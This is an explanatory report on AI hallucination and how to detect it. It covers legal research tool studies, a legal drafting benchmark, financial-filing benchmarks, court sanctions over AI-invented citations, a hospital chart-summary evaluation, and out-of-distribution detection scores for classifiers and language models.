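Ask Practical Law AI did not completely answer most questions, and about half of its complete answers contained a hallucination. It seems about as safe as Lexis+ AI when hallucinations are counted as a share of all questions, because that total includes the questions it didn't completely answer. All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a legal database.

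Answer length also affects the comparison. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, so a typical Westlaw answer had more claims that could be wrong. Westlaw's hallucination rate was nearly twice Lexis+ AI's per answer, but only about 20% higher per word. A lawyer still has to check the whole answer, and longer answers take more time to check.

Invented law is the best-known kind of legal hallucination, partly because lawyers have submitted fictitious cases to courts. These tools did sometimes invent law. Westlaw, for example, quoted a paragraph from the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. But nearly all the examples that Magesh and colleagues discuss involve real sources that the tools described wrongly:

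- Westlaw cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. U.S.* for the opposite of what the court held.
- Lexis+ AI described a rule on vehicle searches as current law and cited the very case that had overturned it.
- When asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named a real case that another judge had decided.

A lawyer can quickly catch an invented case by looking up the citation, but that would not expose any of these errors, because the cited cases exist. The lawyer has to read the case and check whether it is still good law. For this reason, Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases. In numerous answers, Westlaw also stated a proposition from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software was hiding citations to overruled cases, which would have removed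 the best clue that something was wrong.

The tools also failed at different stages. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. (One hallucination can have several causes.) A detector that compares the answer with the retrieved documents could catch Westlaw's misreading of a case, but it might miss the error in an answer that accurately summarizes the wrong case.

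The study provides only weak evidence on whether the tools hallucinate more on unfamiliar material. Seventy of the questions concerned particular jurisdictions, overturned cases or new developments, and the tools hallucinated slightly more often on these than on general questions. But this group mixes recent changes with old disagreements between courts, and its questions may be harder. Magesh and colleagues also deliberately chose difficult questions, so their rates are not estimates for everyday legal research. The tools have probably changed a good deal since 2024.

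### Legal work from supplied documents

In Artificial Analysis' more recent *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, models must produce finished legal work from a set of client documents. The legal software company Harvey designed its 120 private tasks, which cover 24 areas of law. In a similar public task, the model reviews a target company's contracts before an acquisition and reports which ones restrict a change of ownership. Harvey describes the documents for each task as a closed set containing everything needed for the work, so graders can check the model's statements against them.

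Three language models judge whether the work meets a list of criteria and check it for hallucinations. They class a hallucination as material if it would mislead a reader on a substantive point. A model's score is the average share of judges that find its work meets every criterion, but a single material hallucination reduces the score for that task to zero. The table shows eight of the 15 highest-scoring entries.

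| Model | Score | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 (Max) | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Max) | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Max) | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 |
| Grok 4.7 (Xhigh) | 9.4% | 92.8% | 0.74 |
| Qwen4 Max | 9.4% | 91.2% | 0.36 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Max) | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 |
| GPT-6 Astra (Max) | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 |
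| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 |

The best models on this test rarely produce material hallucinations. Their rate of 0.03 per task is about four across all 120 tasks. But the highest-scoring model, OpenAI's Astra for Law, gets only 20.8%. Its hallucinations could have zeroed at most about 3% of the tasks, so it lost nearly all its points by missing criteria. It met 94.4% of them, but if a task had 27 independent criteria, a model with that success rate would meet all of them only about 21% of the time.

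Muse Spark 1.3 met the largest share of the criteria of any model in the top 15, so it would have ranked first among them if graders had only checked whether the required points were present. But it also had the highest number of material hallucinations, about 200 in total. One possible reason is that a report with more content meets more criteria and also contains more claims that can be wrong.

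A model that does well on factual questions can still be unreliable when working from documents. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on AA-Omniscience but made 0.75 material hallucinations per legal task, 25 times as many as GPT-6 Astra. Higher effort doesn't reliably help, since Fable 5.2 made fewer material hallucinations at medium effort (0.56) than at maximum effort.

The three judges on the legal test, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5, come from companies whose models it ranks. The models with the fewest hallucinations are all from OpenAI, which also makes GPT-6 Sol. Artificial Analysis found little sign that judges favoured their own company's models, and it averages the three judges' results to limit any bias. The gap between 0.03 and 0.75 also seems too large for one lenient judge to explain. It would still be useful for lawyers to check a sample of the verdicts.

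Because the tasks are private, the models probably did not see them in training. But the test has no matching set of familiar tasks, so it does not show whether novelty causes errors. Comparing areas of law would not show this either, because each area has only five tasks and a single task can change an area's score by up to 20 points.

### Company filings and financial tables

A model can get a financial report wrong by misreading a figure, miscalculating or adding something the source doesn't support. Suppose a company's filing shows revenue of $480 million this year and $400 million last year, so revenue grew by 20%. A model that gives last year's revenue as $440 million has misread the figure. A model that copies both figures correctly but reports growth of 16.7% has miscalculated, because it divided the increase by this year's revenue. A model that correctly reports 20% but adds that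 demand in Asia drove the growth has made an unsupported claim if the filing gives no reason for the growth.

All of these are hallucinations, but they need different checks. Software can compare a figure with the table and redo a calculation, but a person or another model has to read the rest of the filing to check the claim about Asia. One error can also cause another. If the model misreads last year's revenue as $440 million and then calculates growth correctly from that number, it will wrongly report 9.1%. A grader would find two errors when counting false statements, but only one when counting causes.

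Two benchmarks from 2025 test different parts of this problem. In FAITH, the model must work out a number that has been hidden in the text of a large American company's annual report, using the rest of the document, including the tables. This tests whether the model gets figures and calculations right, but not whether it gives unsupported explanations. In PHANTOM, the model receives part of a company filing, a question and an answer, and must judge whether the answer is hallucinated. The results therefore measure how well models detect hallucinations, not how often they produce them.

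PHANTOM varies the length of the extract and the position of the relevant passage, which are two ways an input can be unusual. Varying how familiar the model is with the company's figures would require a different design. Annual reports are public, so a model may correctly reproduce last year's revenue from its training data without using the table. Researchers could change the revenue in a filing from $400 million to $410 million, much as Alzahrani and colleagues edited familiar pictures. If the model still answered $400 million, it would probably be relying on its training data. Filings published after the model's training ended would provide a more natural test.

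Developers often report financial ability as an overall score. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 had the highest score of any model on Hebbia's Finance Benchmark, with substantial gains in working with documents, charts and tables. The trading firm IMC also found that the model did very well on nearly all its trading-analysis tests, including looking up facts. These are good signs, but they don't provide a hallucination rate, because a model can also lose points by leaving something out. The legal results for Muse Spark 1.3 show that a model can meet most of a test's criteria and still hallucinate often.

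An investment firm could measure the rates itself by counting each kind of error separately. Suppose it checks 200 reports, each with 40 figures, 10 calculations and 5 explanations, and finds 8 wrong figures, 20 wrong calculations and 50 unsupported explanations. The error rates are 0.1% for figures, 1% for calculations and 5% for explanations, so the firm should spend most of its checking time on the explanations. The overall error rate, 78 out of 11,000 or 0.7%, would not show this difference. If the firm also recorded which reports covered a type of company it had not tested before, it could see whether any of the rates was higher for those reports.

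## Errors recorded in real use

Records of real use contain only the errors that somebody noticed and wrote down. They are good evidence of what can go wrong and who catches it, but weak evidence of how often errors happen. Graded tests do measure how often a model errs, though only on tasks that somebody has chosen. Courts supply many of the public examples from real use, because judges publish their decisions and opposing lawyers have a reason to look for each other's mistakes.

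### The count of court decisions

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a public database of court decisions about material that AI made up. On October 10, 2026, it held 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them from the United States, according to an analysis by the legal data company Vaquill (2026). It held 1,455 on May 17, so Charlotin added about five a day between those dates, though some may be older decisions that he found late.

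Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which the court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated content. An accusation from the other side is normally not enough, although Charlotin makes exceptions for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the AI use. He does not try to track every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

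Of the American entries, 885 involve people representing themselves and 587 involve lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries record a professional sanction, so the total is not a count of punished lawyers. The total also differs from the number of errors, because one decision can cover many. For *Mata v. Avianca*, a well-known New York case from 2023, Charlotin lists ten items of fabricated case law, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases.

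British counts depend heavily on which cases they include. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), a barrister's list that includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 affected cases in 2026. In one of these, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had invented. In another, a police officer asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would bring the highest sentence and make a judge weep. That request was improper whether or not the statement contained anything false, so the Bureau's total is not purely a count of hallucinations.

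American entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Lawyers were also using AI tools more, so the increase does not show that the tools got worse. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If lawyers file twice as many AI-assisted briefs and the share with a fake citation falls by a third, the number with fake citations still rises by a third. Judges may also be checking more carefully than they did in 2024.

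The database can't show which products are safest, because in 466 of the 587 entries involving lawyers, the tool is unidentified or the court only implied that one was used. ChatGPT is the tool named most often, but roughly 30 to 40 entries name a product sold to lawyers.

### Invented cases on both sides

Both sides in a lawsuit have a reason to check citations, but they may not do it. In *Tom Withers, III v. City of Aberdeen*, a Louisiana lawyer sued a Mississippi city over legal fees. Three briefs cited six cases that do not exist, four in the city's briefs and two in the plaintiff's. Judge Sharion Aycock discovered this when her court could not find the cases, according to the sanctions order of the US District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi. None of the four lawyers knew about the fake cases in their own briefs until she ordered them to explain, so neither side had alerted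 the other.

Two of the lawyers had used AI tools without verifying the citations. The other two, the local counsel, had allowed their signatures on briefs they had not checked. In June 2026 Aycock fined the drafters $2,500 and $3,500 and barred them from appearing in her court for two years. She fined the local lawyers $1,000 each and removed them from the case.

After Aycock raised the alarm, one of the local lawyers checked every citation in her side's filings. She found several other filings that misstated the law, a fake quotation, and one of the invented cases in a separate filing.

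The city's lawyer may also have run into an out-of-distribution error. She told the court her firm's research software covered the states where the firm usually practised. She practised mainly in Texas, Louisiana and Florida, and this was her only Mississippi case. She later said the software was supposed to cover the whole region, but Aycock found that she knew its makers had not designed it for Mississippi law. If the makers tested it only on the firm's usual states, a Mississippi question was out-of-distribution.

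It is unclear whether that caused the fake citations. The plaintiff's lawyer used a different program, and it invented Mississippi cases too.

The city's lawyer also pointed out that her statements of law were correct, even though the cases she cited for them did not exist. Judge Aycock gave her no credit for this, calling it, in another judge's words, a "stroke of pure luck".

### Real cases with false descriptions

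Lawyers have also filed false descriptions of real cases, the kind of error that Magesh and colleagues found in legal research tools. Vice Chancellor Lori Will of Delaware's Court of Chancery described such errors in a July 2026 order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (Will, 2026). The plaintiffs' lawyer used generative AI to revise a brief and filed it without verifying the citations. Five days later, the defendants' lawyers told the court that the brief contained made-up quotations and legal propositions.

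The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a corrected brief the next day that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions. For example, it cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real 2002 decision, for the principle that fiduciaries almost always have financial interests aligned with the organizations they serve. (Fiduciaries are people, such as company directors, who must act in someone else's interest.) Will found nothing about that principle in the decision, which concerns the use of company money for personal benefit.

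The correction arguably made the errors harder to find. Anyone can search a decision for a quoted sentence and see that it isn't there. Without the quotation marks, the reader has to read the decision and judge whether it supports the claim.

The cited cases may not all have been real. The lawyer told the court that they were, and Brinsa accepts this in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. But Will's order also mentions fictitious citations, so the brief may have contained both kinds of error.

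Brinsa reports that Will eventually ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally. The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had delegated the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. His clients won the fee dispute anyway, so the outcome of a case is a poor indicator of whether the brief was accurate.

Other courts have found similar mixtures of errors. The US District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that five lawyers signed filings containing both fabricated and misrepresented legal authority. In an Oregon case that Vaquill describes, the judge called it a coverup when lawyers deleted the fake cases but left in the statements of law those cases had been cited to support.

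### Errors in a judge's own order

Courts can also introduce errors themselves. In July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a Mississippi law restricting diversity programs in public schools and colleges. His order named as plaintiffs 11 people and organizations that had never been parties to the case (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case*). It also attributed four phrases to the law that are not in it, and cited declarations from four people who do not appear in the record.

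The state's lawyers reported the errors two days later, and Wingate replaced the order. The replacement still cited a Fourth Circuit decision that does not exist, and the news outlet Mississippi Today questioned the citation that month. Wingate later explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, on an early draft that entered the public record by mistake. In October 2026, a federal appeals court overturned his later injunction in the same case and ordered the case reassigned to another judge.

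The errors about who was suing the state and what the law said were probably obvious to the state's lawyers, who already knew both. Someone had to look up the invented decision to notice that it wasn't real, and it was still there after a round of corrections.

### A hospital's chart summaries

Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, studied a tool that the software company Epic had built into the record system at UC San Diego Health. The tool used GPT-4 to summarize notes that a doctor selected from a patient's chart. In August and September 2024, ten physicians gave feedback on the tool as part of a safety test before its launch. They used recent records of real patients, but worked in a test environment.

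The physicians wrote comments on 147 summaries. Two reviewers sorted the comments and found 71 instances of praise for accurate or relevant content, 46 reports of missing information, 20 of confusing information and 5 of hallucinated or wrong information.

These figures are not error rates, because nobody checked every sentence against the notes, whereas the clinicians in Asgari and colleagues' study did. A physician can notice an omission only by already knowing the missing fact or by reading the original notes. Kahl and colleagues also consider missing information harder to detect than hallucinations, so the true number of omissions was probably above 46. However, some of the 46 may reflect different needs, because the tool used the same prompt for emergency and primary care physicians, who look for different things in a chart.

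Another 27 comments concerned technical limits, mainly on length. The notes and summary together could not exceed 8,192 tokens, a very small limit by current standards, and one physician complained that the tool could summarize only two notes. If an important diagnosis appears only in a third note, a detector that compares the summary with the two notes the model received will not detect the omission.

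The most serious hallucination that Kahl and colleagues discuss changed the severity of a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. According to the physician's comment, the stenosis was severe in the cardiology note but moderate in the summary. (The article's main text reverses the two.) A doctor who trusted that summary might have delayed treatment. "Moderate" is a plausible word there, so only someone who read the note could tell that it was wrong. Aortic stenosis is also a common diagnosis, and nothing in the article suggests that the patient's chart was unusual.

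The physicians also had to rate each summary as positive or negative on the vendor's form, and they rated some summaries positive while criticizing them in their comments. A hospital that kept only the ratings would have lost those criticisms.

### Records that hospitals and financial firms hold

An error like the one about aortic stenosis may never become public. A doctor who notices it can correct the chart or file a report in the hospital's incident system, which outsiders usually can't read. The vendor may hear about it too. In the United States, makers of medical devices must report certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration, which publishes many of the reports. But software that only summarizes notes for a doctor may not count as a medical device.

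Incident reports are also poorly suited to finding drift, a gradual distribution shift after a system goes into use. Suppose a hospital's model reads 1,000 chest films a month and errs on 5% of films of upright patients and 15% of films of patients lying down. If the share of patients lying down grows from 10% to 30%, the model's errors rise from 60 to 80 a month. But if staff notice and report only one error in ten, reports rise from six to eight a month, which could easily be chance. The hospital would need graded results for each kind of film to see what had happened.

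Financial firms also hold most of the records of their own mistakes. Suppose a model drafts a letter telling a client that a fund charges 0.4% a year when it charges 0.9%. An employee notices a week later, and the firm sends a corrected letter. The client has both letters, and the firm's compliance department may log the error. A regulator might find it during an inspection, but the public will probably never hear of it unless the regulator brings a case or the client sues.

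Mistakes in a listed company's published accounts are easier to see, because the company has to correct the important ones publicly. However, it may correct a figure without disclosing that a language model produced the wrong one. Enforcement cases that mention AI don't always involve model errors either. For example, regulators have penalized investment firms for exaggerating their use of AI.

For these reasons, a lack of published incidents at a bank or hospital would be weak evidence that its model works well. It might only mean that the people who noticed the errors had no reason to publish them.

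### Why the records favour hallucinations

Errors differ greatly in how much work it takes to expose them. The table gives some examples, starting with the easiest.

| Error | What would expose it |
|---|---|
| A brief cites an invented case | Looking up the citation |
| A brief attributes a made-up quotation to a real case | Searching the decision for the quoted words |
| A brief misdescribes a real case | Reading the decision |
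| A summary changes "severe" to "moderate" | Comparing the summary with the note |
| A summary omits an important diagnosis | Reading the whole chart |
| A model misses more collapsed lungs when patients are lying down | Grading many films of each kind and comparing the error rates |

An opponent in a lawsuit can expose an invented case in a few minutes and may gain from doing so. A higher miss rate on one kind of X-ray is harder to expose because no single error proves it. Each missed collapsed lung looks like an isolated mistake, and a radiologist who spots one has no particular reason to connect it with the patient's position.

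A record of incidents can be badly distorted when some errors are easier to notice than others. Suppose a legal research tool makes 100 errors in a year. In 20 it invents a case, and in the other 80 it applies the wrong rule to a question from an unfamiliar state, without inventing anything. If opponents and judges notice half of the invented cases and 5% of the wrong rules, the record will contain ten invented cases and four wrong rules. Invented cases then make up 71% of the recorded errors but only 20% of the actual ones. A firm that chose a detector to match this record would focus on the smaller problem.

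Charlotin's inclusion rule adds to this effect, though it is reasonable given the database's purpose. The Mississippi city's lawyer's error fell within the database's scope because her software invented cases. Suppose the software had instead applied a Texas rule to the Mississippi contract and cited a real Mississippi case on the same general subject. Looking up the citation would not have revealed the error. Even if Aycock had noticed it, she might have treated it as an ordinary legal error, and the decision would not have met Charlotin's rule.

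The database also lacks the details needed to identify which recorded errors were out-of-distribution. It lists the court, the type of party, the area of law and sometimes the tool, but not what the tool's makers had trained or tested it on.

People sometimes hide AI's role in an error. Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor who filed a document with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings. When the court asked about them, he said he had filed a draft by mistake and did not disclose that an AI tool had produced the errors. The Justice Department later found that he had intentionally violated his professional obligations. Without that investigation, the incident might have been mistaken for a clerical error.

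Calculating an error rate from a count of cases requires the number of filings in which people used AI. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) described the 719 cases then in Charlotin's database as a tiny fraction of American litigation, and argued that the number would probably still be small if it included undetected cases. That may be true as a share of all lawsuits, but many filings involve no AI, so the comparison doesn't show much about how risky it is to use AI for a brief.

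It is hard to calculate an error rate for AI-assisted court filings because the total number of such filings is hard to establish. Brinsa reports that Stanford researchers examined 127,518 civil complaints filed between 2020 and 2026 in four county courts in California and Oklahoma. The full title of Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* acknowledges that proving it "is another matter". For calibration, the researchers used documented hallucination cases, which are cases that somebody caught. Filings whose authors checked the citations, or whose errors nobody noticed, may look different.

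## Detectors of unfamiliar inputs and what they miss

Records of real use rarely reveal out-of-distribution errors, so a hospital or law firm may want software that flags unfamiliar inputs before anyone relies on the answer. Researchers developed most such detectors for image classifiers, programs that give each picture one label from a fixed list. The best detectors catch most inputs that are very different from the reference distribution, but they miss many that are only slightly different. Even a perfect detector would miss every hallucination on an ordinary question, because the input is familiar.

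### Four standard scores

An image classifier converts a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and uses them to compute a logit for each label. Two of the standard scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs use the logits, and two use the features.

The maximum softmax probability is the probability that the classifier gives its top label. If the logits are z_1 to z_K, then

maximum softmax probability = max_k e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

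Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, used this score to find both wrong answers and unfamiliar inputs. They warned that the probability on its own is a misleading guide to confidence. The energy score uses the same logits differently:

energy score = log Σ_j e^(z_j)

Higher values mean "more familiar" for both scores. The table gives invented logits for a classifier with three labels.

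| Picture | Logits (airplane, cat, truck) | Maximum softmax probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | 0, 5, 1 | 0.98 | 5.0 |
| An unfamiliar animal | −3, 2, −2 | 0.98 | 2.0 |
| A cat sitting on a truck | 0, 5, 5 | 0.50 | 5.7 |

The softmax probability depends only on the differences between logits, so it is the same for the first two pictures. It is lowest for the third, which contains nothing unfamiliar. The energy score ranks these three pictures correctly, but it would fail on an unfamiliar picture that produced high logits.

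In *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) work with CLIP, whose logits measure how well an image matches each label the user has typed. Their score, LogitGap, is the average difference between the top logit and the others. They found that this difference is usually larger for familiar images. But LogitGap also doesn't depend on the overall level of the logits, so the cat and the unfamiliar animal both score 4.5.

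Mahalanobis distance measures how far a picture's features *f* are from the average features μ of a label, relative to how much the features normally vary:

squared distance = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records that variation. The detector uses the distance to the closest label. Suppose there are only two features, which are uncorrelated for cats and have averages of 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A picture at (2, 0) has a squared distance of (2/2)² = 1, and one at (0, 2) has (2/0.5)² = 16. Both are an ordinary distance of 2 from the average, but the second scores higher because cats rarely vary that much in the second feature.

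The nearest-neighbour score is the distance from an input to its *k*-th closest training example. If the stored cats are at (−2, 0), (0, 0.5) and (2.5, 0), and *k* is 1, the two pictures score 0.5 and 1.5. This method does not assume that familiar examples form a neat cluster, but it can need many examples. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) reports that, on one network, the method's AUROC fell from 0.778 with all the training data to 0.448 with 1% of it.

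### What changes for a language model

A language model also picks from a list each time it writes a token. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, use this similarity to adapt out-of-distribution scores to detect hallucination. But the list is the model's whole vocabulary, and a low top probability may only mean that several tokens are acceptable, as "reports" and "describes" both are after "The patient".

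An answer also has many tokens, so a detector has to combine their probabilities. The usual way is perplexity, whose logarithm is

−(1/T) Σ_t log p(y_t | earlier tokens, input)

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time.

Low perplexity does not reliably indicate a familiar input. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fine-tuned a model to summarize BBC news and tested it on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Its perplexity tended to be lower on the unfamiliar articles, so using perplexity to detect them worked worse than chance (AUROC 0.424). A common failure was to summarize a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". A stock sentence like that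 may be easy to predict, which would give a useless summary low perplexity.

Ren and colleagues got better results by averaging the model's hidden states over all tokens and measuring the Mahalanobis distance of the average. A language model has no fixed labels, so they fitted a single cluster to all the training text. *Rainproof* (2022) shows that the hidden states can form several clusters, so their overall average may not resemble any real text.

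Averaging can also hide unusual tokens. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two-token texts. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to about (0, 0), so the average cannot distinguish them. AP-OOD instead learns which tokens to give more weight. The table shows the paper's AUROCs for a summarizer trained on BBC news and a translator trained on a standard English–French collection. Perplexity is computed on the output, and the other two methods use the input.

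| Unfamiliar text | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizer: CNN and Daily Mail | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Summarizer: 38 other news publications | 0.53 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Summarizer: Reddit posts | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Translator: medical text | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Translator: legal text | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

AP-OOD nearly solves the summarization tests but is much weaker on medical and legal text. Ren and colleagues also found that none of their methods flagged the legal text as unfamiliar. Almost half of its individual words overlapped with the training data, more than for any other test set. Ordinary words can have special meanings in law ("consideration", for example, is what each side gives in exchange under a contract), so a detector that responds mainly to vocabulary could treat such a text as familiar.

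Commercial models pose a further obstacle because their training data are undisclosed. Hofmann and colleagues add that "in-distribution" is ambiguous for a model trained in several phases. A hospital can use its own tested cases as the reference, but the vendor may not reveal the model's hidden states. The hospital then has to compute the features with another model, and these may not capture the differences that affect the first model.

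### The wrong question

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the standard scores do not measure whether an input came from a different distribution. Logits measure a network's confidence about which of its labels fits, and feature distances measure how unusual its representation of the input is. Training a network only to tell familiar labels apart does little to make it encode whether an input came from a different distribution.

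In one experiment, a network trained on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks classified 95% of new pictures of these things correctly. But when the network was shown dogs, Mahalanobis distance separated them from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'. Fur and ears are probably enough to tell a cat from a truck, so the network never had to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog. Similarly, a network trained to separate healthy lungs from collapsed ones might ignore the signs of a third condition.

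Confidence failed in a similar test, where a small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Familiar pictures can also cause uncertainty, as with the cat on the truck. When Li and colleagues tested whether logit-based scores could distinguish photographs that fit several labels from photographs of unfamiliar things, the scores reached an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 networks and three sets of unfamiliar images, a softmax threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of unfamiliar ones.

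They found the same weakness in BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At the same kind of threshold, the scores accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from image captions and 83% to 88% of pairs from a Wikipedia question-answering set. The caption result is less damaging because those pairs came with the same task and possible answers, so BART may have judged many of them correctly, and a useful detector would have accepted those.

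A better detector might do more with the same features. To estimate how much more, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learned from labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. They call the gap between the oracle's AUROC on new images and 1.0 irreducible error. On a hard set of unfamiliar photographs, this error was still over 0.05 for the largest network they tested, which had trained on internet-scale data. "Irreducible" is a little too strong, since a linear classifier can only use a weighted sum of features, and a more flexible one might do better. But the oracle had a big advantage over an ordinary detector, because it had trained on examples of the unfamiliar images it had to find.

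Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues chose the most useful combinations of features with hindsight, the AUROC for Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that helped with one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse for others, so a hospital would have to know which kind to expect before it could choose the right features.

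Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, measured a similar gap in 19 comparisons covering images, documents and text. Classifiers trained on labelled unfamiliar examples had AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00. Detectors fitted only to familiar data usually scored 0.02 to 0.10 lower when the unfamiliar inputs resembled the familiar data, and almost the same on one very different set of images. The largest gap was for newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, where the best detector scored about 0.60 and the classifier 0.88. The objection is therefore sound, but its practical importance varies a lot.

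In Balachandran's study, the detector first scored an AUROC of 0.326 on a document test, much worse than guessing. Memos were labeled unfamiliar in the test, but the training data included memos, so the detector correctly treated them as familiar. Retraining without memos raised the AUROC to 0.911. A hospital could make the same mistake by labeling children's X-rays unfamiliar while leaving some in its reference set.

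One way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to train the network with an extra label for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with keyboards and porcupines as the familiar categories, and cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network then recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. They also tested outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about a varied set of outside examples. This improved detection of most new categories but cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar categories whose appearance had changed. For a hospital that mainly wants its model to keep working after it replaces a scanner, the lost accuracy would outweigh the better detection.

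### The limits of likelihood

A generative model learns how probable each input is, so it might seem better suited to the task. If it has learned the reference distribution well, one could flag any input with a low probability. But by Bayes' rule, the odds that an input *x* is unfamiliar are proportional to

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

and a model of familiar data provides only the denominator.

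Li and colleagues illustrate the difficulty using an example in which each input is a single number. Familiar numbers follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar numbers gives −2 and 2 the same probability. Yet if both kinds are equally common, −2 is about 400 times more likely to be familiar than unfamiliar, while 2 is about seven times more likely to be unfamiliar. The perfect model's AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far below 0 would give larger numbers lower probabilities and reach an AUROC of 0.92.

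The same thing happened with real data. As Li and colleagues made a statistical model of image features fit familiar images less well, it got steadily better at detecting unfamiliar ones.

An unfamiliar input can even have a higher likelihood than the familiar ones. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 flips is all heads, which is about 11 million times more probable than any particular sequence with 60 heads. But there are so many sequences with roughly 60 heads that one of them almost always occurs instead. A detector that flagged only improbable sequences would accept 100 heads.

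Li and colleagues cite several studies in which generative models gave unfamiliar images higher likelihoods than familiar ones. One reason is that such models can learn patterns among neighbouring pixels that many kinds of image share. Li and colleagues also tested a leading type of image generator. It often reconstructed pictures of textures accurately despite never having trained on them, and its training loss distinguished those pictures from familiar ones very poorly.

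What a likelihood-based detector flags also depends on the level of detail the model learns. If a reference set is half dogs and half cats, with 1,000 equally common breeds of dog and 10 of cat, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed. A model that learned the breeds would therefore make every dog look more suspicious than every cat, which doesn't help someone trying to detect horses. Whoever builds the detector has to decide which differences count, because likelihood doesn't determine this.

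### Methods that combine signals

Newer detectors combine several scores in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Li and colleagues tried a simple version, adding the softmax score to the Mahalanobis score. The combined score helped some networks detect textures but had no clear advantage on their other tests.

CORE makes the signals more independent. It splits a picture's features into the part that determines the logit of the predicted label and the remainder, which doesn't affect it. For familiar pictures with the same label, the remainders tend to point in a similar direction. CORE adds the energy score to a measure of how well a new picture's remainder matches that direction, so it can detect an unfamiliar picture even when its logits are high. Its mean AUROC across five combinations of network and training data was 0.849, compared with 0.806 for energy alone. This was only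 slightly better than the best of 16 other methods, a version of Mahalanobis distance, which reached 0.836. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that CORE is weaker when the unfamiliar categories closely resemble the familiar ones.

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, worked on that harder case. For each label, their method finds the 16 directions in feature space that pictures with that label activate most, and measures Mahalanobis distance along those directions only. It then adds the result, at half weight, to another detector's score. This improved detection of similar but unfamiliar images in all 126 combinations of 18 detectors and seven networks. On the three main networks, the best combined detectors still reached only 0.81 to 0.82 on similar images, compared with 0.93 to 0.96 on very different ones. On similar images, they therefore put almost one pair in five in the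 wrong order.

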